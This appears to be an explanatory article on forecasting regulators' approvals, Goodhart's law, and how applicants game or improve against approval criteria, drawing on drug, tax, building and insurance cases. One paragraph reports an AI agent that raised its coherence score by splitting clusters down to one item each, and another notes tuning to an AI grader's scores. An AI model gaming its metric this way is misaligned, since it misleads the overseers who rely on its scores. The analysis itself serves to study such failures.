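# AI that predicts what regulators will approve, and whether approval still tracks quality

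## How can an approval criterion come apart from the quality it stands for?

Many products and plans need permission before anyone may use them. A drug company must satisfy a medicines regulator before selling a new drug, a builder needs a permit, and a new charity in the United States applies to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for tax exemption. Some AI developers give new models to outside evaluators before release. The *approver* is whoever makes the decision, such as an agency, inspector, court or evaluator, and the *applicant* is the party that needs it.

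Applicants have always tried to guess what approvers will accept, and they increasingly use AI to do it. An *approval model* is a model, built from rules or past decisions, that forecasts what an approver will decide or object to. An applicant can use the forecast to fix the product or only the submission. Fixing only the submission is possible because of a gap, much older than AI, between what an approver can check and what the approver wants.

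An approver wants a *target quality* that nobody can observe directly on the day of the decision, so the approver measures or reads a *criterion* instead. An IRS officer handling a small charity's application wants an organisation that will really spend its money on charity, but reads a short form, mostly checkboxes, on which the founders attest that they meet the legal requirements. A building inspector compares drawings with the building code and wants a roof that will hold in a storm twenty years from now. A drug regulator may look at whether tumours shrank, when the point of the drug is to help patients live longer. An AI evaluator scores a model's answers to a set of test prompts and wants to know how the model will act once millions of people use it.

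*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G, the target quality, but has incomplete knowledge of it. The regulator therefore uses a proxy M as the approval criterion and permits anything for which M is at or above some threshold c.

Approvers usually have practical reasons for judging by a stand-in. Sometimes the quality itself would take years to observe. *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent* (2017), a report by the US drug regulator, the FDA, notes that trials may have to be larger and longer when a disease is chronic or when the event a drug should prevent is rare. The FDA therefore accepts a stand-in, such as blood pressure for stroke risk, when there is enough evidence that it predicts the outcome. Sometimes there are too many applicants to examine closely. The Treasury's inspector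 general for tax, TIGTA (2026), counts about 1.9 million tax-exempt entities under IRS oversight. The division responsible for them, which also covers retirement plans and government bodies, has shrunk from 2,286 staff to 1,590, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *After 'Smooth' 2025 Tax Season, Taxpayer Advocate Anticipates Challenges This Year*. That leaves about 1,200 organisations for each employee, too many for one person to visit.

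### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of what goes wrong with proxies comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. He had estimated how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on lending and relying on interest rates instead. It broke down within a couple of years. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls being struck that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In what he calls "a jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney, he wrote that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

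The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, on the auditing of British universities. Goodhart's original is less blunt and describes only a tendency. He attributed much of the breakdown to the policy change itself, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates, and did not blame cheating. A short entry under his name, *Goodhart's law* (2018), adds a point relevant to approvers. Authorities that have set a target like to show that it is working, so they may go easy on people they can see manipulating it.

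Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, had independently reached a similar law. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Both the measurement and the activity it measures get worse. One of his cases was a teaching scheme in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer showed how much the pupils had learned, and lesson time went to the answers to one test.

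None of this is a reason to abandon criteria. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, starts from the premise that metrics are useful and treats some of the distortion as unavoidable. The practical problem is identifying which kind of distortion is present, and the two laws are too general to help with that.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

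*Regressional* failure can occur even when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose M equals G plus random noise. An approver who passes only products with high M selects for both high G and lucky noise, so the approved products' G will on average be lower than their M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates are seldom the best. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, products that score 20 points above average are, on average, only 10 points above average in quality. An approver who knows how much of the variation in scores comes from noise can adjust for it.

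Drug development has many examples. Companies take a drug into large phase 3 trials only if the smaller phase 2 trials looked good, so they are selecting on a noisy M. Bitopertin, a schizophrenia drug, cut negative symptoms such as social withdrawal by 25% relative to placebo in a phase 2 trial of more than 320 patients. Three phase 3 trials then followed over 1,800 patients, and two found no significant benefit. The FDA report collects 22 such reversals. Effectiveness failed to hold up in 14, safety in one, and both in seven. The agency picked these cases from a larger pool as illustrations, so they don't give a failure rate. It also does not try to explain each one, and luck in phase 2 may not fully explain any of them.

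The damage from noise depends on how extreme the errors can get. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still means a better product on average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large differences in quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the highest scorers.

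In *extremal* failure, the link between M and G holds only in the range where people have observed it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was designed for. If a building-code writer used such readings to decide how strong roofs must be, the link between recorded wind and damage would hold for ordinary gusts but break for the storms the rule is meant to cover. Applicants can also cause this kind of failure. A designer whose software searches thousands of layouts for the cheapest one that satisfies a structural formula may end up with a building unlike any that engineers considered when they fitted the formula.

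*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent assigned to improve a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent was scored on how coherent the clusters were. Because more and smaller clusters raised the score, it kept adding them until the deep levels of the hierarchy held clusters of one item each, which were perfectly coherent but useless. The engineers limited the number of levels and added another metric. Even so, none of 15 runs met all three of their usability criteria at once, which they took as a sign that the conflict between the criteria was structural. Adding criteria does not guarantee that any product can meet them all.

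*Causal* failure happens when someone acts on a measure M that does not bring about the goal G. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example. Longer answers from an AI model may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length would make answers longer without making them better. The equivalent in drug trials is the *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for the patient benefit a trial is meant to show. Brivanib, a liver-cancer drug, acted on tumours in phase 2, and phase 3 confirmed that it did. Yet patients on it lived a median of 9.5 months, against 9.9 on the existing drug, sorafenib. That result alone would not rule out brivanib as a useful second drug, since sorafenib itself lengthens life. But in a further trial of 395 patients, brivanib did not significantly lengthen survival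 even compared with placebo. Its side effects may have cancelled some benefit, or the effect on tumours may have been the wrong thing to aim at. In either case, an approver who looked only at the tumours would have missed the lack of a significant survival benefit.

*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Additional Skepticism of Form 1023-EZ* describes sham charities that won IRS recognition, many under names almost identical to those of well-known charities; 56 of the shams had used the short form. Honest applicants also have a reason to care about M itself, because approval depends on it. Something similar can happen when the approver is a machine. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that developers who tune a search engine to one AI grader's scores may raise those scores while making the results less useful to people. The paper bases this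 warning on experience with older metrics and does not measure the effect.

The adversarial kind works through the other three rather than being a truly separate statistical pattern. Applicants with their own aims look for lucky noise, untested extremes, or changes that raise the score without improving quality. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the size of the effect depends on how much optimisation power goes into the proxy. An approval model increases that power because an applicant can use it to test a thousand submissions before filing one.

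### Improvement, gaming, bluffing and fraud

A builder whose planned roof is too weak for the local wind can fit stronger rafters. This is *improvement*, a change that raises the chance of approval by raising the target quality. The builder can instead reinforce only the few joints that the inspector usually looks at, leaving the roof as likely to fail as before. This is *gaming*, which raises the chance of approval without raising the target quality, whether or not it breaks a rule. The builder can also change nothing, file honest drawings, and hope that a busy reviewer will miss the fault. This is *bluffing*, applying with a product known to be bad because the chance of approval makes applying worthwhile. Finally, the builder can draw in rafters that will never be installed. This is *fraud*, or gaming by deception. Fraud is the easiest of these to condemn, though not always the most common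 or the most harmful.

Whether a change is an improvement or gaming depends on its effect, not on the applicant's motives. A list of changes from an approval model can easily include both changes that strengthen a roof and changes that only please the reviewer, and the builder who follows it may not know which are which.

### What the pass rate cannot show

Suppose 1,000 applicants each submit a product, and half of the products are good, meaning they have the target quality. The criterion passes 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones, so the approver approves 450 good products and 50 bad ones. The *approval validity*, which is the share of approved products that are good, is therefore 90%. Now suppose applicants learn what the approver looks for. We can compare two ways they might use this knowledge.

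| Situation | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Total approved | Approval validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 450 | 50 | 500 | 90% |
| Bad applicants learn to pass 60% of the time | 450 | 300 | 750 | 60% |
| 250 bad applicants repair their product | 675 | 25 | 700 | about 96% |

Approvals go up in both cases, so an agency could report either as a success, citing better-prepared applicants and fewer refusals, even though in one of them the number of bad products on the market has risen sixfold.

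An approver can't find the answer from the exact size of the rise either. Write g for the share of applicants who are good, p for the chance that a good product passes and q for the chance that a bad one does. The pass rate is gp + (1 − g)q, and approval validity is gp divided by the pass rate. An approver who sees only the pass rate cannot work out both g and q. If the bad applicants had learned to pass 50% of the time instead of 60%, exactly 700 products would have passed, the same as after the repairs, but only 64% of them would have been good.

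Somebody has to examine the products themselves to tell the two cases apart. Of 100 approved products picked at random, about 36 would turn out bad in one case and about 4 in the other. Approval validity also leaves out the good products that the approver refused, so an approver can keep it close to 100% by approving almost nothing.

Validity is rarely measured, but it has been for Form 1023-EZ, the short IRS application for charities introduced in 2014. Applicants attest that they qualify and do not have to demonstrate it, according to *Research and Related Studies* by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers. Accounting Today's *Many tax-exempt charities don't meet IRS requirements* reports that the IRS approved 94% of these applications, although the agency's own reviews of some applicants before the decision found that 25% did not qualify. If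 those reviews were representative, then even if all six refusals in every hundred applications went to unqualified groups, 19 of every 25 unqualified groups were still approved. Stokeld (2020), in *Many Groups Granted Tax-Exempt Status Don't Qualify*, reports that 46% of the approved groups sampled by the advocate's office failed the legal "organizational test" because their founding documents lacked an adequate statement of purpose, an adequate clause on what happens to the assets if the group dissolves, or both.

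About 54% of approvals were valid by that test. But the test is itself a criterion, and it checks documents. A soup kitchen with a badly drafted charter would fail it but might still feed people, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service acknowledges that a group's status also depends on how it operates. The figure doesn't distinguish founders who misunderstood the box they ticked from those who knew their answer was false, and most of the 46% may well be honest mistakes. To learn more about applicants, the IRS added a 255-character field in 2018 for their mission or main activities. Its procedures accepted any description within the scope of the law, and the Taxpayer Advocate's next study found a higher rate of wrong approvals than before.

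## How do applicants predict an approver's decision, and how well does it work?

When an approver has decided thousands of cases, the simplest way to predict the next decision is to fit a classifier to the past ones. A researcher records a set of facts about each old application (the *features*) and whether it was approved, and a program finds the combination of features that best separates the approved applications from the rest. Given the same facts about a new application, the program returns a probability of approval, but no reasons. Other approval models can identify specific problems with an application. A language model can list likely objections, as a reviewer would, and plan-checking software can identify the clause of the building code that a drawing breaks.

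### Forecasting drug approvals

After a phase 2 trial, a drug company has to decide whether to pay for phase 3. Companies typically start from the historical approval rate for that kind of drug and adjust it after a discussion, according to *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). A classifier might give them a better estimate. In *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals* (2017), Lo, Siah and Wong fitted classifiers to data from 2003 to 2015 on several thousand drug-indication pairs, each of which is one drug aimed at one disease. The data had over 140 features and many missing values, which they filled with statistical estimates so they could keep the incomplete cases.

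Researchers usually score such a model by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen approved drug a higher probability of approval than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Lo and colleagues reached 0.78 for drugs that had finished phase 2 and 0.81 for those that had finished phase 3.

Novartis, the Swiss drug company, then invited its own staff to beat that model. More than 300 people in over 50 teams submitted about 3,000 models between late 2019 and early 2020. Their dataset contained 6,901 drug-indication pairs with phase 2 trials that ended between 1999 and early 2019, and 11.5% of the pairs had ended in approval. The teams trained their models on pairs whose outcomes were known before 2016 and forecast the rest. On those later cases, the earlier MIT method, retrained on the same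 data, again scored 0.78, while the two best teams scored 0.88 and 0.84. The winners, mostly biostatisticians, averaged three models. Two were decision-tree models that used 263 features, and the third was a simpler statistical model that included the winners' own judgement about a few of those features.

An AUC of 0.88 is good, but it measures only how well a model ranks successes above failures, not the share of forecasts that were right. Only 186 of the 1,998 pairs in the test data succeeded, so a program that predicted failure every time would have been right 91% of the time, with an AUC of 0.5. A vendor's claim of "90% accuracy" therefore means little until we know how many applications succeed anyway. A model can also rank drugs well while giving all of them probabilities that are far too high. Novartis ranked its teams mainly by another score, log loss, which heavily penalizes confident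 forecasts that turn out wrong.

The winning scores were also partly due to a quirk of the test. Drugs fail faster than they win approval, so of the trials that finished after 2018 and already had a known outcome, only 1.8% had led to approval. Both top teams noticed this and lowered their forecasts of approval for recent trials. The adjustment improved their scores but, as Siah and colleagues acknowledge, it has little practical value for a company with a new drug.

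Better models are surely possible now. The runner-up team weighted words in the trial records' free text by how often they occurred, which added almost nothing, but a modern language model can do much more with the same text. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues, 2026) lists a system called InClinico that combines text with molecular and trial-design data. It also scores 0.88, but it forecasts the result of a phase 2 trial rather than approval.

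### Standards, habits and the name on the application

The most useful features in the MIT study were the trial's outcome, status, length and number of patients, whether the drug was already approved for another disease, and the sponsor's past success with other drugs. The Novartis teams largely confirmed this. One of the winners' strongest predictors was whether a phase 2 trial had enrolled more patients than usual for the disease. The runners-up found that a cancer drug was five times as likely to succeed if it already had an approval.

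Some of these features reflect what a regulator is supposed to care about, such as whether a trial met its goals, which is evidence that the drug works. The sponsor's track record, however, isn't a property of the drug. If a veteran company and a newcomer submitted the same molecule with the same trial results, a model that relies on track record would give the veteran better odds of approval.

The veteran's odds might really be better for several reasons. Experienced companies may drop weak drugs sooner and run cleaner trials, in which case the track record is a proxy for quality that the database doesn't capture. They may also know how to write an application and when to ask for a meeting. Reviewers may give familiar companies the benefit of the doubt. The runners-up found that a strong track record was associated with higher success rates in diseases where companies had run few trials,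 which is consistent with both the veteran's skill and the reviewers' trust. The model learns whatever has correlated with approval, without separating these explanations, so its forecasts reflect any habits of the approver as well as the approver's standards.

This matters once an applicant acts on the forecast. A small company could raise its drug's predicted probability of approval by licensing the drug to a large partner. The public may get better evidence about the drug if the partner then runs a better phase 3 trial, but if the partner adds only its name to the application, the drug and the evidence are unchanged.

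The Novartis data also mix the approver's decisions with the applicants' own. A pair counted as a success if the drug was registered or launched in at least one country, and as a failure if development was suspended or ended. A drug that a company dropped to save money therefore counted as a failure, as did one that a regulator refused. Some features revealed the outcome, such as a trial halted because the company had changed its priorities, or the lack of a registered generic name, which a company has no reason to seek once it has given up on a drug. Siah and colleagues warn that not all such information exists when a company has to make its decision.

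Participants also complained that the data lacked detailed safety and efficacy results and any measure of whether the drug's mechanism made biological sense, all of which are central to a regulator's review. Forecasts can be surprisingly accurate without this information. That doesn't mean regulators ignore it, since strong evidence probably goes along with the features the teams did have.

### Courts and building departments

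Tax disputes give a modeller more information than drug databases do, because judges publish their reasons. Blue J, a Canadian company founded by the law professors Benjamin Alarie, Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon, sells forecasts of how a court would rule on a tax position. A typical question is whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. To build a model, someone reads past judgments, records who owned the tools, who set the hours and who stood to lose money, and trains a classifier to predict the rulings from those facts. A taxpayer can then enter the same facts about their own case and get the probability of a given ruling.

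Testing a tool like this on past judgments tends to overstate how accurate it will be on new cases. Judges write up the facts after deciding the case, and may give most space to the ones that support the ruling. A taxpayer planning a transaction has messier facts that no judge has sorted. Past judgments also leave out settled disputes, which may differ from those that went to judgment.

Software can check permit plans against the building code without using past decisions. A programmer turns a clause of the code into a test, such as a minimum stair width, and the software measures the stair in the digital plan and lists the clauses that the plan seems to break. The checker can miss a violation or flag a sound design, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake is more common. It also applies only the written standard, so it can't account for a plan reviewer who always asks about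 drainage, and it can do little with a clause that requires something to be "adequate". A classifier trained on that office's decisions might learn both the reviewer's habit and what the office accepts as "adequate".

### Anticipating the objections

Language models can forecast an approver's objections without special training if their general training data includes enough text about how the approver behaves. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, measured this for American health insurers, which often require a doctor to get permission before they pay for a treatment. Here the insurer is the approver and the doctor's letter is the submission.

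The two researchers wrote 45 fictional cases in five medical specialties and had three mid-priced models write a letter for each. Every prompt contained the patient's diagnosis, history and insurance plan. For each case, the researchers had also noted the insurer's most likely ground for refusal, such as a rule that patients must try two cheaper drugs first (*step therapy*), but did not show this note to the models. They scored each letter from 0 to 2 on six criteria, including whether it addressed the hidden objection.

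| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total score, out of 12 | 11.98 | 11.82 | 11.69 |
| Average score for anticipating the objection, out of 2 | 1.98 | 1.89 | 1.80 |
| Step-therapy cases with full marks for anticipation | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Letters with billing codes | 22 of 45 | 23 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Letters that asked for a specific period of cover | 12 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

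All three models wrote letters for the same patients and reproduced the medical facts almost perfectly. Claude scored 0.29 points higher than GPT-4o. Anticipating the insurer's objections accounted for 0.18 points of that lead and arguing the medical need for 0.11, so most of the difference came from knowledge of the insurer.

In one knee-arthritis case, the insurer would pay for a certain injection only after steroid injections and physiotherapy had failed. All three letters mentioned the relevant treatments, but none said that the patient had therefore met the insurer's rule. Adding that true statement might win approval, but it wouldn't make the injection any more suitable for the patient.

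The scores come from a rubric, and no insurer saw the letters. Awan and Raza acknowledge that a high score doesn't guarantee approval. The averages are so close to the maximum that the rubric can't separate good letters from excellent ones. The missing billing codes also suggest that some letters with full marks might have stalled in an insurer's computer system. A model can't easily anticipate an objection that hardly anyone has written about publicly, and the models did worst where insurers' rules were new, varied between insurers or were left to discretion. For example, no model got full marks on a request for a heart drug approved in 2022.

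A language model's explanation of its forecast also need not match the approver's reasons. In *DrugReasoner*, Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani, Motahharynia and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether a molecule would win approval and to explain the prediction. The model compares the molecule's chemical properties with those of five similar approved molecules and five similar unapproved ones. Its AUC on the test set was 0.725. But the "unapproved" molecules were still at the preclinical stage, so no regulator had rejected them. The model learned to recognize molecules that resemble marketed drugs, and its fluent explanations describe that resemblance. A conventional classifier that gave no explanations scored higher on the same test, at 0.785, although it did much worse on an outside set of 25 drugs, which is too small for a firm conclusion.

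### The FDA's rejection letters

The natural training data for a model that lists objections is a large set of real ones. When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter* that lists the deficiencies and often suggests fixes. The agency long kept these letters confidential for drugs that never reached the market, so companies could describe them as they liked. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases included only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, about 14%. A model trained on press releases would have learned from only a small fraction of the FDA's objections.

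In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into one public database. All of them concerned products that the agency later approved, and most were already public in scattered files, according to RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters*. A model trained on that batch alone would learn only from objections that companies had overcome. That September the agency partly filled the gap by releasing 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications, and it promised to publish new letters promptly. Users can now search the database by company and download the letters, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Makes Good on Promise to Publish CRLs for Unapproved Drugs* (2025).

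Prompt release didn't last long. In April 2026, a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA, arguing that the policy broke confidentiality laws and asking that companies get a say in what the agency blacks out. The agency paused publication that month but confirmed the pause only in July. Days later it released 14 more letters, and a spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the pause was over. In October, FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) committed the agency to being "as forthcoming as possible" about its scientific reasons. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported an apparent new pause. But by 2 December the agency had posted its letters on two drugs it turned down in November, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026), which advised other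 companies to read the letters closely.

The FDA says it publishes the letters partly to help developers "avoid common missteps". Some companies already have software that looks for patterns in regulators' past responses. Peer AI, a San Francisco start-up, says its platform analyses them by disease area, type of submission and review committee, and warns a company of likely questions before it files. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, says it uses AI to find the questions that regulators keep asking it. Pharmaceutical Technology interviewed both companies but gives no measured accuracy for either tool, so these are the companies' own descriptions. Companies have a clear incentive to anticipate regulators' objections. Peer AI's chief executive cites a 2014 FDA paper in which half of the new drugs studied failed to win approval at the first attempt, and those that succeeded later took a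 median of 435 extra days.

The same article suggests that many rejections stem more from how companies package their data than from the quality of the data. If so, a tool that fixes only the packaging could get the same drug to patients much sooner. But Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA to publish in real time all Complete Response Letters* reports that 74% of the first 200 or so letters cited quality or manufacturing issues. Some of those issues may be missing paperwork, while others may require changes at the factory.

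Past letters can also mislead when the approver asks for something new. One of the two drugs refused in November was ivonescimab, for lung cancer. Its developer, Summit Therapeutics, said that the FDA wanted a statistically significant gain in overall survival, and that no approved treatment in that setting had shown one. On the company's account, a classifier fitted to earlier approvals in that setting could not have learned that the lack of such a gain would lead to refusal. Hobbs is less sympathetic and thinks the FDA's warnings are usually easy to see. Both could be right if the warnings appeared somewhere other than in past decisions.

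### From approval to quality

These accuracy figures don't measure whether the tools lead to better products. The Novartis challenge counted a drug as a success once it was approved or launched, regardless of how it affected patients. Awan and Raza's study stopped even earlier, at the letter. Knapen and colleagues find that researchers have tested most AI tools for clinical trials only on past data or at a single centre, and that evidence of clinical usefulness is limited.

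To find out whether approval still tracks quality when applicants use prediction models, researchers would have to compare products whose makers used one with similar products whose makers didn't, and follow both groups after approval. For drugs, they could count later safety warnings and withdrawals, or check whether benefits held up in further trials. A simple comparison could mislead, because the companies that adopt these tools first may also have the most money and experience. Assigning the tools at random would solve that problem, and Awan and Raza propose such a trial for insurance letters. Their trial would measure approval rates, turnaround times and doctors' hours, but it would also need to record how the patients fared.

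## When does meeting the criterion improve the product, and when only the score?

An applicant with a good forecast can see what would raise the chance of approval. Whether the applicant then improves the product or only the paperwork depends on how much money and effort each takes and how much each raises the score. Computer scientists and economists have studied this choice mostly in theoretical models where the approver announces a rule and the applicant responds to it. Computer scientists call the subject *strategic classification*.

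### A rule that everyone can read

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Contestant reads it and may change some of their features before Jury sees them, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. Jury anticipates this response and picks the rule that will be most accurate after Contestant has made any changes.

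Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a child's home correlates strongly with success at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can fill the attic with ones nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children whose homes had at least 100 books before the rule was known. If admission is worth 2 to a family and each extra book costs 0.02, a family will buy up to 99 books to get in, so a bar of 100 would admit a family that started with one. If the school sets the bar at 199 instead, it admits exactly the families it wants. A family with 100 books will buy the missing 99, but a family with 99 would need 100 more, which would cost as much as admission is worth, so it won't buy them.

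Hardt and colleagues prove that a program can learn a nearly optimal rule of this kind from examples if the costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do with books. For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. Their method also beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when the simulated spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

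The higher bar is wasteful because a family that already deserved its place may have to buy 99 useless books to keep it. The model also doesn't allow for real improvement, because Jury's accuracy depends on what Contestant was like before the change. If a builder reads the code and fits stronger rafters, approving the new plan would count as a mistake because the planned roof used to be weak, even though this is exactly how a building department wants builders to respond.

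### Which effort a rule can reward

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model both real improvement and effort that raises only the score. In their main example, a teacher sees only a student's test and homework scores and wants the student to study. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework alone. If only one score counts, the student will cheat or copy, because that raises it faster than studying does. But when the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies.

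To replace one hour of studying, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so studying takes less time. If cheating and copying each yielded 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and no choice of weights could make the student study. A more elaborate formula wouldn't help either, provided that it never lowers a student's grade for better scores, because Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such formula can produce the effort the teacher wants, a weighted sum can too. If no weighted sum works, the teacher has to measure something else or make cheating harder.

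In this example, gaming displaces honest work once it yields more than 4 points an hour. An approval model that raised that yield from 3 points to 5 would turn a rule that produced honest work into one that produced none, even though the approver had changed nothing. A building department that reads the drawings and also visits the site is in the same position as the teacher. A sounder design helps builders pass both checks, while better annotations help only with the drawings. The site visit protects quality as long as builders can't easily prepare for each check separately.

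Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that applicants know the rule and always want a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to applicants who may not fully know the rule or which features affect which others. An approval model mainly helps applicants learn the rule. For example, a builder who learns that the department rejects a certain joint may still not know what keeps a roof on.

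### Causes and signs of quality

An approver may not know whether meeting a criterion improves the product. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company gets better applicants, but if good programmers merely tend to contribute, it gets the same applicants with longer lists of contributions. The company's past hiring data could look the same in both cases.

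Miller and colleagues measure a rule by how much the average quality of applicants changes once they respond to it. They say the rule encourages improvement if the average rises, and gaming otherwise. Because this is an average, a rule can pass their test even if many individual applicants game it.

A criterion that is only a sign of quality can sometimes improve quality, so an approver can't simply rule such criteria out. Suppose a regulator looks only at a factory's record of defects, which reflects how well the factory runs but doesn't affect it. If doctoring the record is cheap, nothing else will change. But if well-trained staff make a clean record much cheaper to keep, the company may train its staff, and the factory will run better. In the paper's algebraic version, the average change in quality is −C₁₂, where C₁₂ is the part of the cost that comes from changing the cause and the sign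 together. Under the same rule, quality rises by 0.5 if C₁₂ is −0.5, because the two changes make each other cheaper, and falls by 0.5 if C₁₂ is +0.5.

Miller and colleagues' main theorem is that anyone who could always design rules that encourage improvement could also work out which features cause which. The proof takes two linked features and makes it too hard for applicants to directly change anything but the first. If some rule would still lead them to improve the second, then the first causes the second, and if no such rule exists, the causation runs the other way. Past data alone generally can't settle the direction of causation, so it can't guarantee good incentives either. Experiments can help with both, and Miller and colleagues stress that they haven't proved the problem unsolvable.

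The same limit applies to an approval model fitted to past decisions. In the Novartis data, drugs with larger phase 2 trials succeeded more often, but a company that enlarges its next trial to raise the forecast will help its drug only if trial size was part of the reason those drugs succeeded.

### Which cost does the forecast lower?

A simple cost model shows how an approval model can affect an applicant's choice between improving the product and gaming the score. The score is e + g, where e is the amount of improvement and g is the amount of gaming, and the pass mark is 1. Improvement costs c_e·e²/2 and gaming costs c_g·g²/2. Because of the squares, each further unit costs more than the last, as when a builder fixes the easiest faults first.

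An applicant who wants to pass as cheaply as possible will shift effort between the two until a little more of either would cost the same, which happens when c_e·e = c_g·g. Since e + g = 1, it follows that

e = c_g / (c_e + c_g).

| Effect of the approval model | c_e | c_g | Improvement (e) | Gaming (g) | Applicant's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval model | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
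| Gaming becomes cheaper | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Improvement becomes cheaper | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both become cheaper, gaming more so | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The effect on quality depends on which cost the forecast lowers. Software that finds a stair too narrow to escape down in a fire lowers c_e by pointing to a real defect. Software that finds the phrases an insurer likes lowers c_g. In the table, improvement falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when gaming becomes cheaper and rises to 0.8 when improving does. The applicant saves the same amount and scores 1 in both cases, so it has no financial reason to prefer the tool that finds defects, and the approver can't tell from the score which tool it used.

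In the last row, the tool halves the cost of repairs, but the applicant makes fewer of them because the cost of gaming falls even further. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its software helps companies find real defects, and the products could still get worse. Only the ratio of the two costs affects e, so a tool that cut both to a quarter would leave improvement at 0.5.

This cost model assumes that passing is always worthwhile, so it omits the decision whether to apply. It also gives a unit of gaming the same weight as a unit of improvement, though an approver might be able to change their relative weights.

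### When some applicants game better than others

Suppose every applicant gets the tool that cuts c_g to 0.5. In the cost model, improvement grows in proportion to the pass mark, so an approver can bring improvement back to 0.5 by raising the mark to 2.5. As with the 199 books, this works but is wasteful, because each applicant now spends 1.25 to pass, including 1 on gaming.

The remedy depends on everyone gaming equally well. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why in a model where all manipulation is gaming and quality is fixed. An applicant's observed score is

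x = η + mβγ.

Here η is the score the applicant would get if nothing depended on it, which is what the approver wants to know. The rest of the score is a boost from gaming. It grows with the applicant's gaming ability γ, the weight β the approver gives the score, and m, which measures how easy the score is to manipulate. If γ is the same for everybody, the approver can subtract the same boost from each score and recover η exactly. In this model, the approver loses information only if γ varies, because a score of 80 might then be 75 plus a boost of 5, or 60 plus a boost of 20.

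Approval models could easily make c_g vary more between applicants, at least while only some applicants have them. The next table compares two applicants with the same cost of improvement, c_e = 2. One has no approval model and a c_g of 2. The other has a model that cuts c_g to 0.5.

| Approver's rule | Without the tool: improvement | Without the tool: cost | With the tool: improvement | With the tool: cost |
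|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pass mark of 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.13 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Pass mark of 1, gaming counts half | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

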